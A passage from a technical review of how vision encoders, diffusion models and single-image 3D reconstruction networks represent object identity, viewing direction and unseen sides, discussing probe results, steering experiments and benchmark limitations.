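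These results are weaker than they may seem. The drop in class labelling shows that the shuffled part also contains information about what the objects are. Li and colleagues do not report shuffling a different part of similar size, so some of the damage may come from shuffling any part that large. They also found that DINOv2's attention was stronger between patches that the probe grouped together, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20 in the middle layers they show. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the grouping affects performance on later tasks.

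### How far the grouping reaches

Two random patches of one object are often close together, so a probe could score well just by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance *d* between two patches of one object. The probability of "same object" fell with distance and then levelled off, approximately as

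P(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*.

Here λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and *c* is the level it approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO, a second dataset of everyday scenes, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* was about 0.43. The distance-dependent part of the probability therefore falls to 37% of its starting value after 5.5 patches and to about 7% after 15. CLIP showed a similar decline. In MAE, the same-object information was too weak to measure a decline.

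Large objects contain more distant pairs, so object size might have caused the decline. Singal checked this by comparing objects of similar size. For the largest objects, the probability that DINOv3's patches belonged together was 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart, 0.60 at 6 to 10 patches, and 0.50 beyond 22. Smaller objects followed nearly the same curve. Two other kinds of probe also showed a decline, but its size varied from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe, so the exact range is not a fixed property of the network.

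Singal interprets the level *c* as a weaker component of the grouping that doesn't depend on distance. The value of *c* is hard to interpret on its own because half the training pairs came from the same object and half from different objects, so a probe with no evidence either way would output 0.5. The fit also covers only same-object pairs, so it doesn't measure how much higher they score than different-object pairs at the same distance.

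Other comparisons suggest that the information remaining at a distance is mostly about class. The probe wrongly grouped patches from two different objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when the objects shared a class than when they didn't. Matching the pairs by distance left this gap almost unchanged. A simple comparison of feature similarity produced a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. The probe also grouped parts with wholes, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as two patches of the whole.

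### Views that share no surface

The two relations come apart once a mug turns far enough:

| Pair of patches | Same point | Same object |
|---|---|---|
| The logo from the front and from slightly to one side | Yes | Yes |
| The logo and the rim in one photograph | No | Yes |
| The logo from the front and the chipped handle from behind | No | Yes |
| The logos on two identical mugs | No | No |

A link between an object's front and back has to cover the third pair. Probe3D cannot test this because its pairs of object views always share some surface, and views from exactly opposite sides have no points to match. The same-object relation could hold for that pair, but Li and colleagues and Singal took both patches from a single image. Lilova and colleagues compared patches across images, but only by class. None of these studies tested whether encoder features show that patches from different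 photographs belong to the same individual object.

Results within one image do not reliably predict the results of such a test. Patches of a mug in one photograph share lighting and often a continuous surface, and their positions help to separate the mug from an identical one beside it. These cues are missing when the back of the mug appears in a separate photograph. The class information that survives at a distance cannot replace them, because it would connect the front of one mug to the back of any other.

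If side views were available, matching points could still link an object's front to its back indirectly. The front view shares some surface with the side view, and the side view shares some with the back view, so a system could connect front to back in steps, as an aspect graph does. A frozen encoder that processes each photograph separately cannot do this, so whoever compares its features would have to build the chain. Networks such as DUSt3R and VGGT take in several images and can match them internally.

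An experimenter could extend the same-object probe to two photographs by giving it a patch from the front of one mug and a patch from the back of either that mug or another with the same glaze. The controls would be the same as in the mug test: randomly assigned backs, no visible clue shared by both sides, and test mugs that appeared from all sides in the encoder's training images but not in the probe's. A score above chance would then be evidence that the encoder's weights had stored the link between each mug's front and back.

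## Decoding and editing the viewing direction

Features that change as the camera moves make it hard to match points between views. But if they change in a regular way, a probe can predict the camera's position from them, which means the network has a viewpoint code. Researchers have looked for viewpoint codes using photographs and rendered scenes, and some have tried to change the viewpoint of a generated picture by editing the code.

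### Pose probes on photographs

*ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) labels the *pose* of more than 86,000 objects in photographs, from 200 categories. A pose consists of three angles: how far round the object the camera is, how high the camera is, and how far the object is rotated within the picture. The researchers aligned the categories by hand, for example by making spouts point the same way in every category that has them.

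They then trained one linear classifier per angle on frozen features. The error is the size of the single rotation that would turn the predicted pose into the true one. The table shows the percentage of objects with an error below 30 degrees and below 10 degrees, for networks of similar size.

| Network | All objects, 30° | All objects, 10° | Vehicles, 30° | Sports equipment, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
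| DINOv2 | 56.3 | 26.1 | 74.7 | 23.5 |
| MAE | 46.6 | 21.7 | 58.4 | 20.2 |
| DINO | 42.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| CLIP | 39.7 | 16.8 | 39.8 | 19.3 |
| DeiT III | 36.6 | 14.4 | 35.0 | 16.6 |

MAE comes second, although it did poorly at matching points between views. Among larger versions of the networks, MAE even did better than DINOv2.

The scores are hard to judge because the comparison includes neither an untrained network nor a probe that always gives the most common pose. Most photographs show cars and chairs upright and from roughly eye level, so a constant answer might be right fairly often. Symmetric objects cause another problem. A table looks the same from the front and from behind, so Ma and colleagues labelled tables as if the camera always faced the front, and they gave every bottle an angle of zero around its vertical axis. A probe can learn these conventions even if the network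 holds no information about the camera.

A model may not use an orientation that a probe can read. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reports that a linear predictor could accurately read an object's rotation within the picture from the image embeddings of models that take images and text. Yet when the researchers asked two of these models for the angle, both often answered 90 degrees. The information was also spread widely across the embedding, and the researchers had to replace more than 100,000 of the embedding's numbers to make the predictor give a different image's angle. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), probes could read a nearby bicycle's orientation well from features averaged over its part of the image, but the language component seemed unable to use it.

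### Two spheres at fixed points in the image

A pose probe can succeed using a few simple measurements of the picture. In a video, the whole picture shifts as the camera moves. This shift may help camera-pose probes such as the 256 in *AC3D* (2024), which cover 32 blocks of a video diffusion transformer at 8 noise levels. In still images, the viewing direction may be apparent from where the objects are, how large they look and where their shadows fall.

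Peize Ding designed the scenes in *Beyond the Training Cameras* to remove the first of these cues. Each scene contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor, with one lamp casting shadows. For every camera position, the renderer adjusts the camera's orientation and focal length so that the centres of the spheres fall on the same two pixels. Apparent size, shading, shadows and the perspective of the floor still change. The viewing direction θ is the camera's horizontal angle relative to the line between the spheres and is zero when the camera looks at right angles to that line.

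Ding made 48 such scenes, varying the sizes of the spheres and the distances between them, and rendered them for eight frozen networks. Four are diffusion models: PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2. The others are DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and text. The probe receives only the average features of a small square at the centre of each sphere. This square lies inside the sphere in every view, so any information about the floor or the shadows must have reached it through the network's processing.

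### One plane for all scenes

Let **a** and **b** be the average activations for the red and blue spheres, and let **h** = **a** − **b**. Ding first subtracted the mean of **h** over all the views on one camera path, which removes anything that stays constant along the path, such as the size of the spheres. The remainder, **h̃**, should then depend on the viewing direction as follows:

**h̃**(θ) ≈ *W***u**(θ), with **u**(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ).

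The matrix *W* has two columns, **w**₁ and **w**₂, so the prediction is **w**₁ cos θ + **w**₂ sin θ. It equals **w**₁ at 0 degrees, **w**₂ at 90 degrees and −**w**₁ at 180 degrees. As the camera circles the object, the prediction follows a closed loop in the plane that **w**₁ and **w**₂ define. Using the sine and cosine keeps 359 degrees close to 1 degree. *Factorization of View-Object Manifolds for Joint Object Recognition and Pose Estimation* (2015) describes an earlier recognition model that was designed to place an object's views on a circle. Ding looked for this pattern in networks that were not designed to have it.

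Importantly, Ding's model must use the same *W* for every scene. An ordinary probe doesn't need this, because it could still read the direction if each scene encoded it along different lines in activation space. Ding's model also predicts activations from the viewing direction, like the reverse test of Kutluozen and colleagues, so it measures how much of the variation in activations the direction accounts for.

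On scenes held out from fitting, the plane explained 71% of the variation in **h̃** for PixArt-α, 69% for DINOv2, and between 41% (SigLIP) and 87% (Stable Diffusion 3) for the other networks. When Ding shuffled the directions among the views, the figure for PixArt-α fell to zero. In that network, the variation explained rises from 30% at the input to 42% after block 5, jumps to 71% after block 6, and then declines.

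The 71% applies only after subtracting each path's mean. Without that subtraction, the plane and a constant explain 14% of the variation in PixArt-α's activations, because most of it comes from differences between scenes. The result also depends partly on the noise that diffusion models receive with an image. Ding gave all views of a scene the same noise, and with different noise for each view, the figure was 34%.

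Ding describes the plane as relational because a plane for either sphere's activations alone explained only 5% of the variation. This is hard to reconcile with the 47% Ding reports for both spheres' activations placed side by side. The regression fits each activation separately, so the combined figure should lie between the two single-sphere figures.

A plane is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Ding points out that any activation that varies smoothly as the camera circles a scene will have a component that follows a sine and cosine. It is more surprising that a single *W* works for scenes of different sizes and spacings, but a visible cue that changes the same way in every scene could also produce this.

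### Camera positions outside the probe's training range

Ding trained a linear readout to estimate θ from a network's activations for one image. Random guesses would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. For comparison, Ding used decoders that received only the position and area of each sphere in the image, though some also received the area, offset and shape of its shadow. The best of these other decoders was an MLP.

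Ding trained all the decoders on views from cameras on six circular paths in the training scenes, then tested them on eight new scenes with cameras on four elliptical paths. The circles pass through both spheres, so they reach the far side of the pair only at close range, and parts of each ellipse lie where there was no training camera. Ding counted a test view as *within coverage* if the nearest training camera was closer than a quarter of the distance between the spheres, and as *outside coverage* if it was at least half that distance away. The table shows the average error in degrees.

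| Decoder | Within coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Sphere and shadow measurements, MLP | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Sphere measurements, linear | 9.3 | 101.6 |

Within coverage, the MLP does as well as the best networks. Outside coverage, its error is 63 degrees, while seven of the eight networks have errors between 6 and 8 degrees. A test limited to positions within coverage therefore could not distinguish a learned viewpoint code from a handful of measurements. Most probing experiments have this limitation because they draw their training and test images from the same range of cameras.

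Readouts of the networks' inputs, before the first block, also failed outside the range of directions they were trained on, with errors of 73 to 98 degrees. The networks' own processing must therefore have put the direction into a form that a linear map can follow beyond its training range. This form need not be the shared plane, because MAE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most accurate readouts on familiar paths but weaker planes than PixArt-α, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane but extrapolated worst.

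The split tests how far the probe extrapolates. It doesn't test the network in the same way, since the network's original training images may well have included similar viewpoints. The MLP's failure also doesn't show that the networks use more than visible cues, because the MLP received no measurements of the shading on the spheres or the perspective of the floor, and small networks of this kind are often unreliable outside their training range. A vision network could be combining many cues that together remain informative over a wider range.

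### Other shapes and real objects

Ding rendered the same camera positions with other objects, lighting and floors. The table shows the errors outside coverage, in degrees.

| Scene | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Measurements, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, varied light | 8.1 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| Spheres, varied floor | 39.8 | 16.7 | 63.4 |
| Cubes at a random angle to the pair | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
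| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

Within coverage, both networks' errors stayed within 4 degrees for cylinders and aligned cubes. Ding suggests that the readouts relied on surfaces that were misleading outside coverage. If a cube is aligned with the pair, its visible faces indicate θ reliably for the training cameras. But the faces' appearance also depends on the camera's height, and every test view outside coverage used a height that no training camera in a similar direction had. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of a new position from that of a new height.

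The shared plane changed less than the readouts did. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to spheres explained 22% of the variation for cylinders, while a plane fitted to the cylinders explained 35%. For varied lighting and floors, the two planes did equally or almost equally well. A partly shared plane therefore doesn't guarantee that a readout will work at new camera positions.

With scanned household objects, the shared plane almost disappeared. Each scene contained two different objects, both turned at random, and no object appeared in more than one scene. The best shared plane explained 14% of the variation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and no more than 8% in any other network. When Ding fitted a separate plane to each scene for PixArt-α, these planes explained about a quarter of the variation on a path held out from fitting. Readouts trained on a single scene were accurate to within 3 degrees inside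 coverage but failed outside it.

Some readouts trained across scenes did better outside coverage, where the error was 14 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22 degrees for MAE. DINOv2's error fell from 47.5 to 28.2 degrees when Ding averaged features over a larger square, which could also include some background.

Ma and colleagues measure pose angles from an object's own front, so a probe can tell the pose of a car by recognising its headlights. Ding measures the angle from the line between two objects that face in random directions, so knowing where each object's front is doesn't help. A network might therefore do well on Ma and colleagues' task because it recognises the sides of familiar objects, without having a general code for the camera's direction.

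### Removing and rotating the plane in PixArt-α

A readable direction might have no effect on the rest of the network, so Ding edited it in PixArt-α. The edits changed only the tokens inside the two small squares, at block 6, where the plane is strongest. One edit ablated the plane. Another added the difference between **u**(θ + 180°) and **u**(θ), multiplied by *W*, to reverse the direction. Ding then used probes trained on unedited activations to read θ from later blocks.

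| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove six other directions with similar total variation | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Rotate the plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Make a shift of the same size in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

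The last column measures how much the network's noise prediction changed. Removing the six other directions changed this prediction almost four times as much as removing the plane did, but θ could still be decoded nearly as well as before. The effect on θ is therefore specific to the plane, not a result of general damage to the network.

Ding concludes that the direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane, but the figures for the last block suggest a weaker conclusion. The error there is only 13 degrees after the removal, far below the 90 expected by chance, so later blocks must recover most of the information from elsewhere. They could take it from other directions in the edited tokens or from the unedited tokens for the floor and shadows. The large effect at block 7 is also partly automatic, because each block adds its result to the activations it receives, so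 block 7 passes on much of what the edit changed.

Rotating the plane did not establish the opposite viewing direction. At block 7, the probe's readings were about 90 degrees from both the original direction and the opposite one. In later blocks, the readings moved back towards the original.

### Trying to turn the generated view

Ding measured the effect in these tests with further probes. A diffusion model also produces pictures, so Ding could check whether the plane controls the view in them. Ding used *DDIM inversion*, which finds a noisy image from which the model can regenerate a given picture. Without any edits, the model faithfully reproduced 8 of 16 test renderings, and Ding analysed only those 8.

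While the model regenerated each picture, Ding *clamped* the plane by moving the objects' activations, at every denoising step and in blocks 2 to 12, to the position for a view 90 or 180 degrees away. To measure the result, Ding matched each output to the most similar original rendering of the same scene. The generated view moved by an average of 1.9 degrees when the target was 90 degrees away and 1.0 degrees when it was 180, and never by more than about 7. Clamping a random plane didn't move it at all. In true renderings with the camera 90 degrees further round, the blue sphere's area relative to the red one's typically fell by about 60%, but in the edited pictures it rose by about 7%. The edit did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor.

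Ding also tried *gradient guidance*. At each step, a readout at block 6 estimated θ, and the procedure changed the noisy image to bring that estimate closer to the target. The estimate could get within 10 degrees of the target, but the picture kept its original viewpoint. The spheres changed colour instead, and stronger guidance degraded the floor and lighting.

Ding's explanation is that the readout uses only the tokens for the spheres, while the picture's viewpoint depends on evidence spread over the floor, shadows and background. The spheres covered 5% of the image but received 42% of the guidance, about 14 times as much per unit of area as the floor and background. Repainting the spheres was the easiest way to change the readout's output, and it didn't require moving the camera.

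This account fits the results and also explains why the test was difficult. Clamping left all the floor and background tokens unedited, and the model would normally reproduce the old view from the inverted noise. The edits to two small groups of tokens therefore had to override everything else. Their failure is good evidence that this local code doesn't control the whole scene, but a similar edit to every token, starting from fresh noise, might still turn the view.

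*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with video diffusion. The researchers tried to make a ball roll right instead of left by pushing activations along a probe's direction. With directions below full resolution, weak pushes had no reliable effect, and strong ones ruined the video before the ball changed course. They therefore used directions with a separate component for every token.

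### Steering viewpoint in other image generators

Edits that affect the whole picture have had more success. Some of the earliest were in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network generates images from a list of random numbers while another learns to tell them from real ones. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) describes directions of change in these numbers that shift or zoom the picture as if the camera had moved. The zoom soon reached a limit, which the researchers attributed to biases in the training images. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) also describes directions, found without labels, that change the camera's 3D pose.

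Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, did something similar with a diffusion model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. The model is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a small grid of activations and then expands it again. They edited the activations **h** at the narrowest point, an 8-by-8 grid that covers the whole picture.

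To find a direction for turning the head, they generated many faces and used a separate network to estimate which way each one faced. They then took the faces with the most extreme angles and averaged the difference between the two groups:

**v** = average of (**h**⁺ − **h**⁻).

Here **h**⁺ and **h**⁻ come from heads turned to opposite sides. Adding **v** throughout the denoising process turned the generated head. The researchers also found pose directions without labels, by looking for the directions along which activations vary most. Random changes of the same size barely altered the picture, and larger ones degraded it. The researchers did not measure how far the heads turned. The directions they found without labels were also harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms, because those training pictures are less uniform than portraits.

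Several differences could explain why Haas and colleagues' edits worked and Ding's did not. Haas and colleagues changed the whole grid, not just the tokens for particular objects, and they worked with portraits, in which heads appear in similar positions. Turning a head also changes the rest of the picture less than moving a camera round a room does. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

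Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023), in *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, used Stable Diffusion's text input to steer the viewpoint of its images. Keeping Stable Diffusion's weights frozen, they trained a small network to turn a camera position into a made-up word, represented by 768 numbers, which they added to the prompt. In one experiment, they trained this network on six photographs of a single scene. Stable Diffusion then produced good pictures for camera positions between those in the photographs. Outside that range, the object looked right but the viewpoint was wrong.

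They argue that six photographs are too few to teach a new way of controlling the view, so Stable Diffusion must already have contained one, along with some 3D representation of the scene. Ding's coverage split is a reason for caution, because the small network could also have succeeded between training positions by learning to blend familiar pictures, and it failed where the test was more informative.

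A second version, trained on 88 scenes, used one word for the view and another for the scene. The view word also worked to some extent with new objects, such as a brown teddy bear, although the backgrounds still resembled those in the training photographs. This is better evidence that Stable Diffusion has a general way to control viewpoint. But the training scenes shared their camera positions, so the small network had learned those positions from many other scenes. Burgess and colleagues also judged viewpoint control by looking at examples and did not measure it numerically.

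The method in *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) moves the camera without relying on an internal code. It uses depth to calculate how each part of an image should shift for a given camera movement, and merges those shifts into the video as the model generates it.

### Why a viewpoint code leaves out the far side

Suppose two mugs look the same from the front, but one has a red back and the other a blue one. If the camera faces both fronts from the same angle, θ is the same for both, and so is **u**(θ). Even a perfect readout of this code would not tell an experimenter the colour of either back. The code would be the same even if the mugs had no backs. Ding's original scenes could not have tested for information about the hidden side, since a plain red sphere is equally red on the side that the camera cannot see.

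A viewpoint code could still help a network that had stored the colour of the mug's back separately. The code and a planned movement could together determine when the back should come into view, as the labelled moves between Minsky's frames do. The colour would have to come from the stored information about that particular mug.

Steering a generator to turn a head reveals a cheek that was hidden. Haas and colleagues used the same steering direction for different faces, so it cannot contain the details of any one cheek. For an invented face, the rest of the model has to supply those details from what it has learned about faces in general and from the visible half of that face.

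## Producing the unseen side from a single image

Some networks are designed to show an object from behind. They receive one image and output either a picture from another angle or a complete 3D model, so they must contain enough information to produce some version of the unseen side. That information might be about the particular object, or only about what objects of its kind usually look like.

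### A network that draws a car from any angle

In *Multi-view 3D Models from Single Images with a Convolutional Network*, Tatarchenko, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a network that takes an image of a car and a requested camera position. It outputs a picture of the car from that position and a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel.

The network's *encoder* turns the image into a code of 1,024 numbers, using five convolutional layers and a fully connected one. Its *decoder* combines this code with the requested position and expands the result into the new image. The encoder never receives the requested position, so its code has to work for every possible position. Neither part receives the camera position of the original image.

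The researchers used 7,039 computer models of cars from a collection called ShapeNet. For each training example they rendered two random views of one car, gave the network the first and compared its output with the second. If *y* is the true picture, *d* the true depth map, and *ŷ* and *d̂* the network's outputs, training minimised the sum over examples of

‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + 0.1 × |*d* − *d̂*|.

Unlike the training of DINOv2 or CLIP, this task directly rewards information about sides that the input doesn't show.

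Given a side view of a car it had not seen before, the network drew the other views quite accurately. A front view contains little information about the rear, so the network drew a typical one, such as the back of a standard sedan. The views it drew still seemed to show one consistent car. Tatarchenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the network first extracts a 3D representation and then draws it, although a coordinated set of 2D views would look the same.

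The pictures were also slightly blurred, which the researchers attribute to the squared error. Suppose a mug's back is equally likely to be red, counted as 1, or blue, counted as 0. A network that always draws red has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. A network that always draws purple, at 0.5, has an error of 0.25 every time, so training favours purple even though no mug in the collection has a purple back.

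### What the code contains

The researchers compared the codes for five cars, each seen from three angles, and found that different views of the same car gave similar codes. The union unit for dogs' heads also responded similarly to different views, but it discarded most of what distinguished one head from another. The decoder can produce a whole car from the car's code, however, so that code contains information about several sides of the car as well as being similar across views.

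This is closer to a multi-view object representation than anything in the image classifiers, but the evidence is limited. It comes from 15 images of five cars, and two of the cars had similar codes because they had similar shapes. Similar codes may therefore show only that two images contain similar cars, rather than the same car. The codes for two views also can't match fully when one view shows something that can't be predicted from the other, such as a dent, unless the network memorized that car during training.

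In another experiment, the researchers mixed the codes of a car and a bus:

**f** = α **f**_car + (1 − α) **f**_bus.

As α changed, the vehicle changed shape in all the output views together, mostly when α was near 0.5. Changing α is an intervention on the code, so this result shows that the decoder generates every side from the same information, but not that the information includes hidden details of one particular vehicle.

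The researchers also compared the network with a simple search, which finds the training car that looks most like the input and renders it from the requested angle. The search's task was easier because it was given the input's camera position and images without backgrounds. The table shows average errors on new cars. For the search, each column uses the best of three methods. The "difficult" cars were unlike the others.

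| Method | Colour, normal cars | Colour, difficult cars | Depth, normal cars | Depth, difficult cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.0057 | 0.0207 |
| Most similar training car | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.0058 | 0.0221 |

The network was clearly better than the search on colour, perhaps partly because it could copy the visible paint onto the other sides. It was hardly better on depth, which measures shape.

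### Recognising a shape or inferring one

Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, asked whether more advanced networks did anything that such a search could not. They distinguish *reconstruction*, which works out the object's shape from cues such as shading and perspective, from *recognition*, which identifies the object and supplies a known shape. They tested three networks that output 3D shapes (AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks) against two baselines that could only recognise:

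- The *clustering* baseline sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group. An image classifier picks a group, and the baseline outputs its average shape. It can therefore produce only 500 different shapes.
- The *retrieval* baseline converts the image into a short description and outputs the training shape whose description is most similar.

The main score was *intersection over union* (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. Across 55 categories of ShapeNet objects, retrieval had the highest mean and median scores and came first in 30 categories. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. For one motorcycle, the three networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering scored 0.46, and retrieval scored 0.57.

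The researchers then compared the distributions of scores within each category and found no statistically significant difference between the networks and the baselines in the vast majority of categories. They concluded that the networks mainly recognised objects.

Similar scores do not prove that the networks worked the same way as the baselines. One system might make a mug too wide and another might leave off its handle, yet both could get the same IoU. A test that finds no difference also does not prove that there is none. The results do show that recognition was sufficient for scores this high, so the scores are not evidence that the networks did anything more. To find out what the networks did, a researcher would have to check whether they made the same errors as the baselines on the same objects, or examine their activations.

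A network that relies on recognition can also store an object's unseen side. The retrieval baseline stores complete shapes, so given a photograph of a training mug, it would output that mug's true back if it found the right match. For a new mug, it outputs the back of a similar one. The cues that Tatarchenko and colleagues associate with reconstruction describe visible surfaces, so any network has to fill in the far side from what it has learned about that object or others.

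### Datasets and scores that favour recognition

Tatarchenko and colleagues blame the experiments more than the networks. ShapeNet contains many near-duplicates, so a test shape often closely resembles one in the training set. For each test shape, they found the training shape with the highest IoU, which a real system couldn't do because it requires knowing the test shape's true geometry. These retrieved shapes scored much higher than any network's output.

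The usual coordinate system also helps recognition. Most networks output every chair facing the same way, whatever the camera angle, so a network can start from a typical chair and adjust it. When each shape instead had to keep its orientation from the image, retrieval lost more accuracy than OGN and Matryoshka Networks did.

IoU itself can be misleading because the inside of a solid object counts for so much of its volume. A car can have an IoU of 0.59 with a noticeably different vehicle, and half of the retrieval baseline's outputs scored below 0.43. The researchers recommend the *F-score*, which compares surfaces. *Precision* *P* is the percentage of predicted surface points that lie close to the true surface, and *recall* *R* is the percentage of true surface points that lie close to the predicted one. The F-score is

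*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

When "close" was defined strictly and shapes were oriented as in the image, retrieval was no longer clearly the best method. For chairs, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.27 and retrieval scored 0.20. Even the training chairs with the highest IoU scored only 0.23, which suggests that the network did more than select a stored chair.

The F-score still covers the whole object. Suppose a network reconstructs a mug perfectly except that it omits a handle on the far side, and the handle makes up 15% of the mug's surface. Precision is 100% and recall is 85%, so the F-score is about 92%. To measure knowledge of the unseen side, an experimenter would have to score the hidden surface separately.

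### Categories missing from training

Another way to separate recognition from reconstruction is to test a network on a kind of object it has never seen. Bautista, Talbott and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the generalization of learning-based 3D reconstruction*, comparing Occupancy Networks (OccNets) with their own network, 3D43D. OccNets summarise the whole image in one vector and then predict whether each point in space lies inside the object. 3D43D keeps separate features for each part of the image and uses the camera's coordinates. The table shows IoU from a single image.

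| Network | Telephones, after training on 13 categories including them | Telephones, after training on cars, chairs and planes | Ten new categories, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccNets | 0.746 | 0.052 | 0.226 |
| 3D43D | 0.740 | 0.271 | 0.356 |

When OccNets received an object from a new category, they often output an object from the closest familiar category, such as a chair. This is better evidence of recognition than similar average scores, because the error shows where the shape came from. A version of OccNets that used the camera's coordinates did somewhat better, averaging 0.286.

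The two networks did almost equally well on telephones when telephones were in their training data, so no one could have predicted from that score how differently they would handle unfamiliar objects. 3D43D still did far worse on new categories than on familiar ones. Its average rose from 0.356 to 0.520 when it was given five images, which would have shown more of each object's surface.

### How a recent model learns and how researchers score it

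Current image-to-3D models train on far more objects. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that builds a textured 3D object from one photograph. DINOv2 first encodes the photograph and a mask that marks the object. A transformer with 1.2 billion weights then generates a rough shape on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, along with the object's position and orientation. A second transformer adds detail and texture.

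Training had three main stages:

- The model first learned from renderings of 2.7 million computer-made objects, each shown from 24 viewpoints.
- It then learned from 61 million images in which the researchers had pasted such objects into photographs, often partly hidden behind something else.
- Finally it learned from almost a million real photographs. Annotators chose the best of eight candidate shapes for each object, and professional artists modelled some of the hardest cases.

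In the first two stages, the researchers have the complete computer model, so the correct answer includes the object's actual back. In the third, annotators choose the shape that best fits the photograph. Nobody involved needs to have seen the back, so annotators can only judge whether the hidden surfaces look plausible. The researchers used these choices and the artists' models to suppress faults such as missing bottoms and missing symmetry. This makes most objects look better, but it may also make the network less likely to produce an unusual back, even when it is correct.

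Chen and colleagues argue that recognition makes reconstruction possible, rather than being a shortcut, and that it can extend to new objects because these consist of familiar parts. A model that combines a familiar handle with an unfamiliar cup does more than retrieve a stored mug, but it still relies on general knowledge to place the handle on the unseen side.

Their main benchmark has 1,000 photographs, each with a 3D model made by an artist.

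| Model | F-score | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3D | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Hi3DGen | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Trellis | 0.148 | 0.139 |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

SAM 3D is clearly ahead of other models, and people preferred its objects to theirs by at least five to one. But the artists who made the reference shapes worked from the same single photograph as the models, so for the far side, a high score means agreement with an expert's guess. A second benchmark has no reference shapes and measures how well the 3D object matches the input image, so it provides even less evidence about whether the far side is right.

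### Plausible backs and correct backs

A plausible back and a correct one can be evidence of different things. Given a front view of a white mug, a model needs only knowledge of the category to correctly add a handle at the back. Similarly, a model that recognises a particular make of car from the front needs only knowledge of that narrower category to add the right tail lights.

Suppose the model's training included the 500 mugs of the earlier hypothetical test, with their randomly coloured backs. The experimenter gives the model one front view of each of 100 of these mugs and checks the colour of the back it generates. As in the probe test, a model that has learned only what these mugs generally look like would be right half the time. If the model is right for 95 of the 100, and the front views contain no clue to the colour, it must have stored which back goes with which front for those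 particular mugs.

This test doesn't need a probe, because the model's output shows the result. A correctly coloured back also shows that the model used the stored colour, which a probe on frozen features could not establish, but it wouldn't show where the colour was stored. In SAM 3D, for example, it could be in DINOv2 or in either of the later transformers.

SAM 3D learns a distribution of possible objects and samples from it, so it need not produce the purple average that minimises squared error. It could generate a realistic red back on one run and an equally realistic blue one on the next. An experimenter should therefore generate several backs for each mug. If the colour varies between runs, even a realistic back is not evidence that the model has stored that mug's colour.

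### Whether 3D generators copy their training shapes

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested for a different kind of memory, in which models reproduce whole training shapes. They measured the distance from each generated shape to its nearest training shape, and did the same for real shapes held out of training. Their score, *Z*, compares the ranks of these distances. It is negative if the generated shapes tend to be closer to the training set than the held-out shapes are.

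For chairs, the older model LAS-Diffusion scored −7.0 without category labels and produced near-exact copies, while the newer Michelangelo scored 9.3 and produced new designs. Three sizes of Trellis, tested on a training set of about 500,000 objects, scored −0.7, −1.6 and −2.2, with the largest model lowest. Trellis was prompted with descriptions of training objects, so a shape that fitted its prompt well might be close to a training object without being a copy.

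These results make it less likely that recent generators retrieve a stored shape, as the 2019 baselines did. The scored models worked from text, a category label or no input, so the results may not apply to models that start from photographs. The distance measure also compares only silhouettes from ten directions, so it would not detect memorised colours, such as the colour of a mug's back.

### Editing the insides of 3D generators

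*Symmetry Matters* (2025) notes that researchers know much less about how generators work internally than about how language models do. But in two recent studies, researchers changed the activations of 3D models and observed the effect on the output shape.

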